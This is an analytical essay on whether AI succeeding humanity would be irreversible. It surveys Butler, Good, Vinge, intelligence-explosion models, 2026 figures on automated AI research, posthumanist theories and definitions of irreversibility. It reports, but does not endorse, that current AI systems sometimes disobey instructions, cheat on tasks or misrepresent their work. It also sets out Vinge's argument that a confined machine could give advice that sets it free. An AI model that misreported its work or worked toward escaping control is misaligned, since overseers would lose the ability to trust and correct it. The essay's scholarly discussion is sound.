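# Whether a Transition from Human to Posthuman Intelligence Would Be Irreversible

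## The claim that AI will succeed humanity and where it came from

Artificial intelligence (AI) refers both to computer systems that do work that otherwise takes human intelligence and to the field that builds them. Some philosophers, and a fair number of the people who build these systems, expect AI to take over the leading role on Earth from humans and do most of the discovering, deciding and governing that people do now. This succession need not kill anyone, since humans could live on under it, much as horses live on in a world that humans run.

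Many people who expect AI to succeed humanity also assume that nobody could undo the transition, and most have a firm opinion on whether it would be good or bad. They usually make these three claims together.

Whether a transition to AI will happen, whether it could be reversed, and whether it would be good are separate questions. A parliament could hand its country's ministries, courts and central bank to AI systems while keeping its trained civil servants and a law that lets it cancel the arrangement. That transition would be reversible, but whether people were better off would still be an open question. If parliament voted against the handover, there would be no transition, yet it may still be true that no later parliament could have taken the work back if the handover had gone ahead and the civil servants had left with their knowledge. The claim about reversal is conditional, so it can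 be true of an event that never occurs. The plan might also be a bad one even if it never passes, and even if the country could cancel it within a week.

So evidence that AI is improving fast supports only the first claim. The writers who made the idea famous rarely distinguished between the three claims.

### From Butler to Vinge

In June 1863 the Press, a newspaper in Christchurch, New Zealand, printed *Darwin Among the Machines*, a letter by the English writer Samuel Butler, signed "Cellarius". Butler compared the lever, the simplest machine, with the engines of the steamship Great Eastern, and observed that machines were developing far faster than animals or plants ever had. He argued that usefulness to people shaped machines as natural selection shaped living things. People were also giving machines more and more power to regulate themselves, and he expected this power to serve machines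 one day as intellect serves humans. He concluded that humanity was building its own successor and would become to machines what horses and dogs are to people.

The letter is partly a joke (Butler looks forward to "a fertile union between two steam engines"), but it makes all three claims. Butler writes that machine supremacy is only a question of time, and that humans will probably be better off as domestic animals, because the machines will need them for repairs and reproduction and so will treat them well. He then demands the immediate destruction of every machine, and adds that if people find this impossible, the mischief is already done and the machines are beyond their power to destroy. That last inference is weak, because people who refuse to destroy their machines for fear of a miserable life without them could still do so if they accepted the misery.

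Butler had no account of how machines would come to think. Alan Turing, the computing pioneer, sketched one in 1951. He wrote that machines that learn would soon outstrip human powers, and that "at some stage therefore we should have to expect the machines to take control". *AI Risk & Opportunity* (Muehlhauser, 2012) reprints the passage.

The British statistician I. J. Good turned this into an argument and tried out versions of it for several years. In a 1962 essay, he proposed building a machine with the latent intelligence of a small lizard, scaling it up to that of a "baby Newton", teaching it how it was built and asking it to design a better one. *Speculations Concerning the First Ultraintelligent Machine* (1965) contains the version usually cited:

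1. Call a machine ultraintelligent if it can far surpass all the intellectual activities of any human, however clever.
2. Designing machines is one of those intellectual activities.
3. So an ultraintelligent machine could design even better machines.
4. Those machines could design better ones still, and so on.
5. The result would be an "intelligence explosion", which would leave human intelligence far behind.

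Step 4 is not in Good's text. Ord (2026), in *The Dynamics of Intelligence Explosions*, points out that the argument assumes it, and the conclusion depends mainly on it. Step 3 is fairly safe, because if humans managed to design the first such machine, a better designer should be able to improve on it. But an explosion needs every later round of improvement to bring a large enough gain soon enough, even as the remaining improvements get harder to find. If each round brought half the gain of the round before, endless rounds would add up to only twice the first gain.

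The argument also doesn't establish who would be in charge, as Good recognized. In 1965 he called the ultraintelligent machine the last invention that man need ever make, provided that it was docile enough to tell people how to keep it under control. In *Speculations on perceptrons and other automata*, Good (1959) had written that the explosion might bring utopia or the extermination of the human race, depending on how the machines handled the problem. He still wanted the machine built, and his 1965 paper opens by declaring that human survival depends on its early construction.

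Later writers use "superintelligence" to mean an AI that greatly exceeds the best humans in nearly all intellectual work. "Intelligence explosion" now means a dramatic acceleration of AI progress driven by AI itself.

The American roboticist Hans Moravec was more cheerful about machines overtaking humanity. *Mind Children* (1988) describes a "postbiological" future in which the human race has been "usurped by its own artificial progeny", and he denies that this amounts to oblivion. His view relies heavily on the family metaphor, since a takeover by humanity's children looks like an inheritance. Approval of such an outcome is now called successionism. Moravec (1998) later recalled that the book predicted humanlike performance on a $10,000 personal computer within forty years, or by about 2028.

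*The Coming Technological Singularity* (Vinge, 1993) gave the idea its best-known form. Vernor Vinge, a mathematician and science-fiction writer, delivered the essay at a symposium that NASA co-sponsored. He predicted that technology would produce greater-than-human intelligence within thirty years and that "shortly after, the human era will be ended". He meant that human minds would no longer drive progress, though readers sometimes take the line as a prediction of extinction, which he listed only as a possible outcome. Human minds have set the pace until now because people can try things out in their heads instead of waiting for natural selection. Once faster and better minds did the same, humans would be in the position animals are in today, and human models of the future would stop working. Vinge called that point the Singularity. He described four routes to it: AI, computer networks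 that "wake up", close links between people and computers, and improvements to the human brain. In the happiest version, humanity's successors would be humans who had themselves been enhanced.

Vinge went further than Good on control. He argued that competition would defeat any ban, because each advance in automation gives an economic or military edge and a law against it only ensures that someone else gets there first. He also argued that confinement would fail, because a machine that thinks a million times faster than its keepers would have years of its own time to devise helpful advice that incidentally sets it free. Built-in rules strict enough to be safe would make a machine less able than unrestricted rivals, so competition would favour the rivals. The first argument is about whether the transition will happen, and the other two are about whether humans could stay in control. All three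 are informal, and the confinement argument depends on the keepers continuing to act on the machine's advice. Vinge ended by suggesting that the new era would be too different to classify as good or bad.

He also said his prediction would fail if single neurons compute far more than most researchers suppose, because hardware progress would then level off before machines became capable enough to start a runaway increase in intelligence.

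Good thought that someone would probably build an ultraintelligent machine within the twentieth century, but nobody did. Vinge said he would be surprised if greater-than-human intelligence arrived before 2005 or after 2030. That period has not ended yet, and neither has the one Moravec predicted.

### How near the builders say it is

In June 2025, Sam Altman, the head of OpenAI, wrote in his blog post *The Gentle Singularity* that "We are past the event horizon; the takeoff has started." The claim was "hotly debated" on social media, according to Fortune. Altman's evidence was that AI tools already helped scientists, including those who build AI. He called this help with AI research "a larval version of recursive self-improvement", but granted that it was not the same as a system rewriting its own code unaided. He expected systems capable of novel insights in 2026 and perhaps robots doing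 real-world tasks in 2027. He also expected the singularity to arrive "bit by bit", and people in the 2030s to still love their families and swim in lakes.

An event horizon is the boundary of a black hole, and nothing that falls through it can return. Altman gives reasons to think that a change is under way and reasons to welcome it, but the metaphor also implies that the change is irreversible, and the post gives no argument for that.

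*What if automating AI R&D triggers an intelligence explosion?* (Chan, Winter and colleagues, 2026) collects the figures available by September 2026. Its more than twenty authors include Geoffrey Hinton and Yoshua Bengio, two founders of modern machine learning; Jakub Pachocki, OpenAI's chief scientist; and Jack Clark, a co-founder of Anthropic, which makes the Claude models. They wrote in a personal capacity, as Stan (2026) noted in *The window for action may close*.

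Anthropic reports that AI's share of its approved code rose from low single digits in January 2025 to over 80% in May 2026. It also reports that the share of its research and development (R&D) done by AI with people supervising only at a high level rose from 1% in March 2026 to 26% by August. According to GovAI, a research institute, OpenAI said in September that its systems routinely complete R&D tasks that would take its staff days.

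Anthropic's 26% figure is more informative than its figure for code, because writing code is only part of research, and a company whose AI writes four-fifths of its code does not necessarily move five times as fast. Even so, 26% leaves about three-quarters of the work under closer human direction, and the remaining tasks may well be harder. The companies also took these measurements themselves, on their own products. Chan and colleagues call the voluntary reporting incomplete and uneven. They also report that current systems sometimes disobey instructions, cheat on tasks or misrepresent their work, and that GPT-6 fails some of OpenAI's research debugging tasks that experienced researchers can complete.

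Many insiders nevertheless think full automation is close. In *How Should the US Prepare for Increasingly Automated AI R&D?*, Fist, Khan and colleagues (2026) describe a July 2026 letter in which over 1,300 employees of frontier AI companies asked the US government to build the capacity to pace automated AI research. They understand the signatories to be claiming, among other things, that the companies are close to fully automating that research. Chan and colleagues are more cautious. They mention some "tentative extrapolations" in which AI completes months-long AI research projects by mid-2028, and they consider full automation within the next few years a possibility to take seriously.

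They also fear a modern version of Good's loop, in which AI systems enlarge the effective research workforce, that workforce builds better AI systems, and the better systems enlarge it again. Once AI reaches expert level at today's running costs, one leading developer's computers could run the equivalent of millions of top researchers, while such companies now employ thousands. Years of progress might then take months or less. The loop they have in mind relies only on software improvements, because a company can put an improved model to work on research almost at once, while new chips and factories take years.

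### Whether the loop would sustain itself

The same authors say the loop has not yet reached the point of explosion, though they think newer systems are approaching it. An explosion remains "far from certain", as Olson (2026) summarizes in *"Window for action may close" if AI begins improving itself*, and several things could prevent one.

The oldest worry is that research has diminishing returns. In computer hardware, farming and drug development, each further step has taken more research labour than the last. Chan and colleagues express the balance between this rising difficulty and a growing research workforce as a number, *r*, the returns to research effort. After full automation, progress accelerates if *r* is above 1 and fades if it is below 1. Ho and Whitfill estimate from the history of three subfields of AI that *r* is between 1.2 and 1.9. If it stayed in that range and nothing else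 got in the way, the pace of progress would rise tenfold in about a year and a half, and a year's advance at today's speed would take about five weeks. Those are large conditions, and the data are thin and come from decades in which humans did the research.

Computing power may be the more serious obstacle, because researchers need scarce chips to test new ideas. Nobody outside the companies knows whether useful experiments must grow in proportion to the largest training runs. If they must, the limited evidence suggests that software alone cannot produce an intelligence explosion. Training data are a further limit, since the supply of internet text is on course to grow too slowly after 2028 to support even the present pace. Models can generate their own practice material in mathematics and coding, where a computer can check the answer, but checking an answer in biology often requires a slow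 experiment.

Ord's objection concerns time. He begins with an equation from the economics of growth,

$$\frac{dA}{dt} = \delta L^{\lambda} A^{1-\beta}$$

Here *A* is how efficiently an AI uses its computers, *L* is the amount of research labour and δ is the productivity of each researcher. The exponent λ, at most 1, measures how much extra researchers help when some of their work is duplicated, and β measures how quickly good ideas run out. If AI does all the research, labour equals computing power times efficiency, *L = CA*. With *C* fixed, the right-hand side is then proportional to *A* to the power 1 + λ − β. If λ exceeds β, that power is above 1 and *A* goes to infinity at a finite date.

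Ord doubts that anyone who works on such models expects a real infinity. He argues that even approaching one is harder than the equation implies, because in the equation every improvement feeds back instantly. In practice, a developer has to design, train and test a model before it can help to build the next. Ord calls the length of this cycle the generation time, and shows that a vertical climb requires it to shrink rapidly towards zero, however large the gain per cycle. Training runs now take three months or more, which would allow at most four full generations a year. Developers can partly avoid this limit by improving one model repeatedly after its main training.

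This offers limited reassurance, because four generations a year, each twice as capable as the last, would still make AI sixteen times as capable in a year. Ord also identifies a kind of growth that eventually exceeds any exponential but doesn't approach infinity at a fixed date. A government trying to keep up might not be able to tell it from growth that does.

Researchers themselves disagree. For *AI Researchers' Views on Automating AI R&D and Intelligence Explosions*, Field, Douglas and Krueger (2026) interviewed 25 researchers and found academics more sceptical of explosive growth than staff at the leading companies. At a July 2025 workshop held by CSET, a policy research centre at Georgetown University, some participants saw the use of AI in AI research as leading to full automation, while others saw it as a mundane extension of existing software tools. Both the interviews and the workshop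 predate the jump to 26%. That jump makes the "mundane" view harder to defend, but it is little evidence of whether the loop would be self-reinforcing. The pace also depends on people's choices. Stan reports that OpenAI had paused training of its most capable models by the end of September 2026.

An intelligence explosion would not by itself mean that AI had succeeded humanity. Chan and colleagues accept that even generally superhuman AI might not speed up technology much, since experiments, supply chains and regulation take time. A very capable system in a data centre governs nothing until people give it authority or fail to stop it from taking some. They count loss of control among the risks, and GovAI's summary adds the word "irreversibly". Succession could also happen without an explosion. In Butler's letter, people hand over a little more control every day because each machine is useful,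 and that could continue for decades even if the research loop stalled next year.

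## What "posthuman" means

"Posthuman" has no single meaning, and the people who use the word disagree even about whether posthumans already exist. Vinge used it in the subtitle of his essay on the Singularity, "How to Survive in the Post-Human Era".

Critical posthumanism is a tradition in the humanities whose members consider everyone alive today already posthuman. They reject the picture of the human as a self-contained, rational being set above animals and machines. Transhumanists hold that people may, and perhaps should, use technology to exceed present human limits. They reserve the word "posthuman" for beings with abilities far beyond anyone's today, and no such beings exist yet. The philosopher David Roden's speculative posthumanism concerns beings that would descend from humans or human technology but live outside human society. Roden claims only that such beings could exist, and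 doesn't say whether that would be good.

So "the posthuman transition is irreversible" can mean very different things. Someone whose superhuman memory came from a drug might lose it when the drug wore off, while creating a population of machines that no longer needed people for anything might be very hard to undo.

### Critical posthumanism

In the humanism that these authors reject, a person is a rational individual with free will who owns their own body and labour. N. Katherine Hayles, a literary scholar who also trained in chemistry, described this Enlightenment theory in an interview with Damiani (2025), *When We Became Posthuman*. She credits it with helping to free people from serfdom. But it flourished alongside slavery, and she cites Lisa Lowe's argument that the leisure of middle-class English people depended on the work of others on plantations. She also thinks the theory is factually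 wrong, because much human thinking happens without consciousness, people act inside systems that include computers, and their bodies depend on the bacteria that live in them.

Other authors in the tradition make somewhat different criticisms. Donna Haraway used the cyborg, a creature part organism and part machine, to represent a border between humans and machines that *Alignment Is Not Enough* (Pasandi and Pasandi, 2026) describes as having always been porous. The philosopher Rosi Braidotti (2025), in *Posthuman Knowledge*, criticizes both Western humanism and anthropocentrism, the habit of putting humans at the centre of everything. The philosopher Francesca Ferrando also criticizes dualism, the habit of sorting the world into opposed pairs such as mind and body. According to *Posthuman Affirmative Business Ethics*, feminists object to these pairs because they present mind, culture and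 the masculine as active and human, and body, nature and the feminine as passive things to control.

Hayles also adopts the French philosopher Bernard Stiegler's claim that *Homo sapiens* emerged through its use of technology. Her example is fire, which she says led to changes in the jaw and tongue and so to language. If that is right, humans have always had tools.

The best-known statement of the view is an earlier book, Hayles's *How We Became Posthuman* (1999). It starts from Turing's imitation game, in which someone at a terminal exchanges messages with two hidden parties and tries to tell the man from the woman, or the human from the machine. Hayles argues that the guess hardly matters, because anyone who plays has joined a circuit in which their wishes and perceptions run through machines, and so "you have already become posthuman".

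This standard is so low that a Victorian telegraph operator would meet it, and so, on Stiegler's account, might whoever first tamed fire. It also seems odd to say that people *became* posthuman if they were never purely human. On the most sensible reading of Hayles, the change is in how people understand themselves. She writes that attention to the body is turning the Enlightenment's model of the human into the posthuman, which is a change in a theory. In her later book *My Mother Was a Computer*, she says she wanted versions of the posthuman that take the body seriously.

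In *Bacteria to AI*, Hayles (2025) puts humans, other living things and some computer systems into one "integrated cognitive framework". Something can belong in it without being conscious. Hayles counts a bacterium as cognitive because it takes in information from its surroundings, interprets it and acts on it. According to a lecture announcement from the University of Cologne (2025), she has five criteria for a cognitive system and suggests that large language models, the kind of AI behind ChatGPT, also meet them.

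Reviewing N. Katherine Hayles's *Bacteria to AI* for the British Society for Literature and Science, Catherine Bowden writes that Hayles foresees a future in which agency is spread across people and machines that depend on each other. Bowden finds parts of the book's discussion of GPT-3 slightly dated, and Hayles told Damiani that some of the book was already obsolete.

Hayles doesn't think that language models are like people. She points out that human language grew out of bodies that breathe, while a language model has no breath and, in her view, no emotions. According to the notes to the podcast episode *LONGUE DURÉE II Pt. 1 (w/ N. Katherine Hayles)* (Disintegrator, 2026), she thinks such models produce a simulation of natural language, though their world overlaps enough with the human one for communication to work. On another podcast, unSILOed's *Episode 649*, she said that they can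 see the human world from outside and that nothing has done this before. This claim is surprising because the models learned mostly from human writing.

She also told Damiani that human evolution will from now on be "indissolubly bound up with the evolution of artificial intelligence". She supports this claim of irreversibility by saying that humans have always evolved with their technology and that the ties are now closer than ever. But a species that cannot live without tools can still give up a particular tool, as people did with airships and leaded petrol.

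Braidotti (2025), in *Posthuman Ethics for AI*, objects on political grounds to technology companies' talk of a single "humanity" that AI will threaten or improve, because people differ enormously in power and many have never been seen as fully human. She argues that AI systems learn from data in which the dominant group is the norm, so they tend to treat everyone else as noise. She worries about their use in border control and military drones. But she describes herself as a lover of technology, and she wants regulation and alternative systems that marginalized groups can use for their own purposes.

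Her argument complicates the idea of succession, in which "humans" lose the leading role to AI, because most people never had that role. If machines replaced government ministers, a farm labourer might reasonably ask what she had lost. She may still have lost something, since people can vote ministers out, strike against them or outlive them, and it is far from clear that they could do any of this to a machine.

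In *Power Aware Ethics of AI Manifesto*, Mühlhoff (2025) rejects altogether the idea of an evolutionary succession from human to posthuman. He sees AI as a technology that structures relations between people rather than a new creature that has joined society.

Carrigan, in *Posthumanism provides an (inadvertent) intellectual foundation for the legal claim of LLM personhood*, criticizes Braidotti for assuming that extending legal standing beyond humans is always progressive. The appeal is clear for a river or a forest, but a manufacturer could use the legal standing of its robots to shield itself from lawsuits.

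If critical posthumanists are right, there was never a purely human state to leave or return to, so irreversibility cannot mean the loss of an untouched humanity. It can still mean being unable to return to an earlier mixture of people and tools. For example, a parliament that wants to take its ministries back from AI systems needs people who know how to run them with the telephones and spreadsheets they had before. Such a return may or may not be possible, whichever theory of the human is right.

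### Transhumanism

Braidotti accuses transhumanism of neglecting both the state of the planet and the social effects of technology. Critical posthumanists want to discard much of the Enlightenment's picture of the human, whereas transhumanists want to take it further. Roden (2018) explains in *Disconnection at the Limit* that transhumanists hope to cultivate reason and creativity, much as older humanists did, but with the help of AI and genetic engineering.

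The transhumanist philosopher Nick Bostrom gives one of the most widely used definitions of a posthuman, which Roden (2013) discusses in *The Disconnection Thesis*. Bostrom defines a posthuman as a being with at least one central capacity that goes far beyond the maximum "attainable by any current human being without recourse to new technological means". His candidates for such capacities include healthspan (how long a being stays healthy), cognition and emotional dispositions.

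Under this definition, a posthuman must exceed the best that any human could manage in at least one capacity, so being far above average isn't enough. Someone of ordinary intelligence who stayed healthy for five hundred years would qualify. The definition doesn't require the being to have a good life. Roden cites the philosopher Allen Buchanan, who points out that enhancing a capacity makes it work more effectively, which may or may not benefit whoever has it.

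Some transhumanists ask for more than this. Wennemann (2016), in *The Concept of the Posthuman*, quotes Kevin LaGrandeur's description of the posthuman as a state in which the species is "both morally and physically improved", and perhaps immortal. Wennemann thinks the moral and the physical should be separated, because a being could gain intelligence while its moral sense stayed the same or got worse. He proposes two scales, one biological and one moral, with separate labels for posthumans above, at or below the human level on each. The notation is cumbersome, but he is right that the word "posthuman" alone doesn't indicate whether a being would be morally good or bad.

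Roden objects that some posthumans might lose capacities as well as gain them. He imagines descendants who share thoughts directly, in a rich form without language. They might then stop using language and lose the ability to hold beliefs that a sentence can express, such as the belief that snow is white. They would have lost a central human capacity and gained one that humans have no concept for. His other example is the Borg from *Star Trek*, a collective with great intelligence and technical skill whose members can no longer reflect or act for themselves. He therefore prefers the neutral term "alteration" to the transhumanists' term "enhancement".

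The objection is weaker against Bostrom than it may seem, because his definition asks for *at least one* greatly increased capacity, so a being can lose others and still qualify. The Borg collective probably would qualify on cognition, though its individual members might not. A capacity that humans lack altogether is a harder case for Bostrom, since it is unclear what it would mean to exceed the human maximum of something no human does. Roden makes this point in an earlier abstract, *Speculative Posthumanism and The Disconnection Thesis*, when he says that a neutral notion of alteration doesn't presuppose a common measure of human and posthuman abilities.

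Bostrom's definition has a different limitation for the question of succession. It concerns what a being can do, not who governs, so a country could contain thousands of law-abiding posthumans and keep the same government.

### Speculative posthumanism

Roden begins with a claim he labels SP, that people alive now could have descendants who "cease to be human by virtue of a history of technical alteration". This is weaker than Vinge's prediction because it doesn't require an intelligence explosion or even great intelligence. Roden argues only that such descendants are possible, and gives no date or probability. His reason is that evolution has already produced new forms of life, including humans, and he sees nothing special about the present that would stop something equally new from arising with the help of technology.

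SP is only a schema until someone explains what counts as a descendant and what it is to stop being human. Roden thinks biological descent is too narrow, because posthumans might come from AI research, synthetic organisms or uploaded minds, and so need not have human parents in the ordinary sense.

He also argues that humans themselves are partly a product of technology. Dairy farming, for example, favoured genes for digesting milk in adulthood, so early herders unintentionally changed their descendants' bodies. He cites the anthropologist Terrence Deacon's proposal that the early use of symbols favoured brains that were good at learning them. Today humans and their technologies depend on each other. Cities and financial markets would stop without people to run them, and people can multiply large numbers only because they inherited a notation and a method.

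Roden distinguishes narrow humanity, the biological species, from the Wide Human, the whole system of people, tools, institutions and domesticated things that depend on one another. Something belongs to the Wide Human as long as it needs the system to keep functioning and contributes to it to some degree. By this definition, a toothbrush and a pet pig are both wide humans.

With this in place he can define descent. A *wide human descendant* is the result of a technically mediated process that has one of the following causes:

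- (A) a part of the Wide Human, whether biological, technological or a combination of the two;
- (B) another wide human descendant.

The definition is recursive. Clause A covers the first generation of descendants, and clause B covers every later one. A language model trained by engineers is a descendant under A. If machines one day leave the Wide Human and design further machines, those are descendants under B, even though no human helped make them.

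Descent alone doesn't make anything posthuman, since an ordinary toothbrush is also the product of a technical process. The disconnection thesis adds what is missing. A wide human descendant is posthuman if and only if

- (I) technical alteration has caused it to stop belonging to the Wide Human; or
- (II) it is a wide descendant of a being to which that has happened.

Roden compares disconnection with going feral. Feral horses have also left the Wide Human, but they are not posthuman, because they didn't need technical alteration to manage without people. Roden thinks nothing has disconnected yet. Human life has gone through revolutions, such as the change from hunting to farming, but technology has not given any part of the Wide Human the power to function outside it.

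He used "disconnection" differently in the earlier abstract, where it meant the possibility that humans might be unable to understand posthuman lives or judge them by human values. By 2013, it depended on whether something could function and reproduce outside the human system. The later definition is better because a chess program can be hard to understand and still depend on humans.

Read literally, Clause II makes machines permanently posthuman if their ancestors left the Wide Human, even if the machines themselves return, take jobs in human factories and come to rely on people for repairs. Roden's 2018 essay avoids this odd result by requiring that a posthuman *now* act outside the Wide Human. Under that wording, a line of posthumans could rejoin the Wide Human, so the definition leaves open whether the change is permanent.

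The 2018 essay also restricts disconnection to agents. Otherwise any abandoned object, such as a discarded phone, would count as posthuman. For Roden, an agent needs only some "functional autonomy", the power of a self-maintaining system to use the world around it to survive. It needn't be a person or follow any moral rules. But he thinks posthumans should be able to acquire purposes that humans didn't set.

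### Why Roden needs no human essence

A theory of the posthuman could list the properties that make someone human and count a being as posthuman if it loses one of them. Philosophers call a property essential to being human if nothing can be human without it. If rationality were essential, a descendant who lost it would no longer be human, and people could judge the change by asking how bad it is to lose rationality.

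Roden does not use the list. For him, being human in the wide sense means being part of a particular system, somewhat as being a Londoner means belonging to London. A being can stop being part of the system whatever its internal makeup. His thesis allows for a human essence, but he doubts that there is one, because the sciences explain how species and societies arise without appealing to essences. Many philosophers of biology treat a species as one large, scattered individual with a beginning and an end, and Roden treats the Wide Human the same way.

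Properties still matter to him as causes of disconnection. Shared language, for instance, keeps non-speakers out of most of human society. Descendants who no longer thought in sentences might therefore drift away from the rest of humanity, perhaps over many generations. Some might keep enough language to talk to their human relatives, and the disconnection would then be only partial.

The bioethicist Nicholas Agar also avoids essences but relies more on biology. He uses the biologist Ernst Mayr's definition of a species of sexually reproducing organisms as a population that doesn't interbreed with others. On this definition, posthumans would arise only if radical enhancement created a reproductive barrier between enhanced people and everyone else.

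Roden objects that biotechnology could routinely move genes across such a barrier, which would then no longer keep the populations apart. He also points out that the criterion doesn't apply to anything that reproduces without sex, which includes every AI. Agar's test therefore can't be used to judge succession by AI, but it can still be applied to enhanced people, where it has the advantage that biologists know how to find out whether two populations interbreed.

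Wennemann criticizes Roden on different grounds, saying that his account "seems to break the bounds of sense" because it tries to conceive of a being so alien that nobody could grasp it. He asks how anyone could recognize a posthuman as a person if its existence lay outside every human category of personhood. He also notes that a leap has to start from somewhere, and quotes Roden's admission that his idea of the posthuman is "human-relative", since it defines posthumans by their separation from the Wide Human.

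The admission seems harmless. An emigrant is someone who has left a country, and that definition doesn't need to describe where they went. As for the alien being, Roden denies in a 2013 essay that posthumans must be beyond understanding. People might fail to understand them, but without a human essence, nothing fixes in advance what humans can come to understand, and the technology that produces posthumans might also produce intermediaries between them and humans.

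By 2018, however, Roden has moved much closer to Wennemann's worry. He describes a "hyperplastic" agent, which can alter its own structure as finely as it likes without losing the ability to do so again. If beliefs and desires depend on physical structure but nobody can infer them from it, such an agent couldn't predict what it would want after its next alteration. It would have no use for the ideas of belief and desire, and people might not recognize it as an agent at all. Because only agents can disconnect, Roden concedes that his thesis "has no criteria for determining when disconnection occurs".

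That is a serious concession for a theory that defines posthumans by disconnection. But it weakens the theory most in the extreme case of significant hyperplasticity, which Roden allows may be impossible in a world like ours. If people can recognize a machine as an agent, they can still ask whether it keeps itself going and what it needs from humans to do so. Roden also draws ethical conclusions from how hard disconnections are to foresee, but those concern how to make decisions before a disconnection happens.

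### Four test cases

The definitions come apart when applied to particular beings.

| Case | Critical posthumanism | Bostrom | Roden |
|---|---|---|---|
| A person with a brain implant | Posthuman, but so were they before the surgery | Only if the implant raises a central capacity far above the human maximum | No |
| An uploaded mind | Already entangled with machines, but Hayles doubts that a mind can leave its body intact | Probably, on healthspan alone | Not while people run its computers |
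| A 2026 AI agent on rented servers | One part of a system of people and machines | Unclear | No |
| An AI economy that builds and powers itself | No clear answer | Only if it counts as a being, or contains some | Yes, if it is an agent |

Brain implants already let some paralysed people move a cursor. This restores part of an ability most people have, so it doesn't make them posthuman in Bostrom's sense. An implant that gave its owner perfect recall of everything they had ever read probably would. It would not make them posthuman in Roden's sense. If anything, it would tie them more closely to the Wide Human, because they would also depend on a manufacturer and a surgeon. If the surgeon could safely remove the implant, the owner would no longer be posthuman in Bostrom's sense.

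An uploaded mind would be a program that reproduces the workings of a particular person's brain. Wennemann points out that the model of thinking would still be human, even if the program ran much faster. For Bostrom, the program might count as posthuman without being faster, since a program that people can copy and restore could stay in good health for centuries. Hayles objects to the idea behind uploading, which she traces to a habit of treating information as "a kind of bodiless fluid" that flows between containers without loss. She holds that thinking depends on the body that does it, so whatever ran on the computer would think differently from the person who was scanned. Roden cares more about where and how the program runs than about how it thinks. It descends from the Wide Human under clause A, but it remains part of the human system as long as it needs people to keep the computers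 running.

The AI agent, an AI system that carries out long tasks on its own with tools such as a web browser, is the case closest to the present. Suppose one earns money by writing software and uses the money to rent the servers it runs on. It reads faster than any human can, but it may not pass Bostrom's test, because reading speed isn't obviously a central capacity. Chan and colleagues also found that GPT-6 fell short at some research debugging. Bostrom's definition suits enhanced people, but it is awkward to apply to something far above the human range in some respects and below it in others.

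Roden wrote in 2013 that the AI of the time was not disconnected, because it needed humans to build and maintain it and human artefacts to power it. His judgement still holds in 2026, though the claim about building is weaker now that AI, by Anthropic's account, writes most of that company's code. People still run the chip factories and the power grid, and they replace failed parts in data centres. The agent's rent pays for this work, so the agent depends on the Wide Human much as a tenant who works from home does.

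An agent that pursued purposes nobody had given it would meet one of Roden's conditions for being posthuman, but it still wouldn't qualify, because it would stop working without electricity.

People may still be unable to switch such systems off. Roden's test is whether the AI needs people, but whether people could take back the work they have handed over depends just as much on whether they need the AI. A country could come to rely on AI for food distribution and hospital care long before any machine could build a power station. So AI could take over the leading role on Earth without ever being posthuman in Roden's sense.

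An AI economy that mined its own ore, made its own chips and built its own power stations would be Roden's clearest case if it counted as an agent. It might, because his standard for agency is low and the economy would maintain itself and use the world to survive. Roden mentions Charles Stross's novel *Accelerando*, in which trading programs replace conscious participants in the economy and grind up inhabited planets for more productive use. Such an economy fits Bostrom's definition less well, because it may not be a being at all and might contain nobody whose health, mind or feelings had improved.

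Critical posthumanism is of little use here. Braidotti argues that "we are never 'just human'", because people always live entangled with other things. This claim is about what humans depend on, so it doesn't help describe machines that no longer depend on humans.

Even Roden's clearest case, the self-sufficient economy, doesn't settle who would be in control. Suppose the machines in that economy still took orders from an elected government, which kept a working off switch. Under the 2013 definition, they would already be posthuman, because they no longer needed the Wide Human to function. The 2018 wording also requires them to act outside the Wide Human, so they might not count as posthuman until they stopped taking orders.

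## What "irreversible" means

Every change is irreversible in a trivial sense, because time runs in only one direction. The legal scholar Cass Sunstein (2008), in *Two Conceptions of Irreversible Environmental Harm*, gives the example of a man who plays tennis one afternoon instead of working and can never have the afternoon back. Similarly, if a parliament handed its ministries to AI and took them back a week later, AI would still have run them for that week. People who warn that the transition to AI would be irreversible presumably mean something stronger.

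In *The Concept of Irreversibility* (2007), the philosopher Neil Manson distinguishes thermodynamic, medical and economic senses of "irreversible". For each, he asks what kind of thing it applies to and whether it only describes a change or also judges it.

Physicists call a process irreversible if nothing can return the system to its starting state without leaving a lasting change somewhere else, as when milk mixes into coffee. This definition doesn't help with a transition to posthuman intelligence, because nearly everything people do is irreversible in this sense, including taking control back from a machine.

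Doctors call damage irreversible when no treatment would restore what the patient has lost. This depends on the treatments available, so a ruined heart valve was irreversible until surgeons learned to replace valves. In medicine the word also implies that the change is bad, since nobody calls a recovery irreversible.

In economics, an investment is irreversible to the extent that the investor cannot get back its cost. Sunstein's examples include advertising, whose cost a firm cannot recover, and office computers, which it can resell for part of what it paid.

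Sunstein thinks that people who worry about irreversible harm to the environment have two things in mind. One is a loss of flexibility. Once loggers have cleared a forest, nobody can decide to keep it, even if it turns out to have been worth more standing, so it can make sense to pay something now to keep the choice open. The other is the loss of something unique. If a species of tiger dies out, neither money nor other animals can replace it. Sunstein adds that this doesn't make the tiger infinitely valuable, and that people will pay only a limited amount to save it. *Irreversibility* (Sunstein, 2010) applies both ideas to public health, including the overuse of antibiotics.

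Succession could involve either loss without the other. A government that replaced its tax office with an AI system and scrapped the old one would lose flexibility, but few people would regret losing the office itself. When the last fluent speaker of a language dies, something unique disappears, even if nobody still had a decision to make about it.

Neither kind of loss has to be serious. Sunstein points out that nobody takes special precautions to save wisdom teeth, although an extracted tooth is gone forever.

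### A definition with four blanks

On one reading that Sunstein considers, an effect is irreversible if restoring the earlier state is impossible or extremely difficult "on a relevant timescale". Whether a change counts as irreversible then depends on how much someone is willing to spend and how long they can wait, and also on how they describe the change, as the tennis example shows. With succession, it also depends on who would do the restoring, because the change might take power away from the people who wanted to undo it.

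These points suggest defining irreversibility relative to an actor, a cost limit, a time limit and a set of features to be restored. A change is irreversible in this sense if nothing the actor could do afterward would restore those features within both limits.

Calling a change "irreversible" tells readers little unless the writer specifies what would be restored, who would restore it, how long they would have, and how much they could spend. For example, people could investigate the claim that the present government could not restore human-run courts within five years for less than a tenth of its budget. Someone might agree with that claim and still think the change was reversible because they had fifty years in mind.

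The definition includes the words "after the change" because an actor can use only what the change has left them. A parliament, for example, may no longer have the civil servants who knew the work. Allowing more time or money for a reversal can only make it easier, but delaying the attempt can make it harder.

### Existence, control, skills and the wish to return

Human extinction differs from even the worst reversible disaster because no humans would be left to undo it. If ten thousand people survived a disaster, their descendants might repopulate the Earth over many centuries. This difference does not settle whether someone other than a human could bring humans back after extinction.

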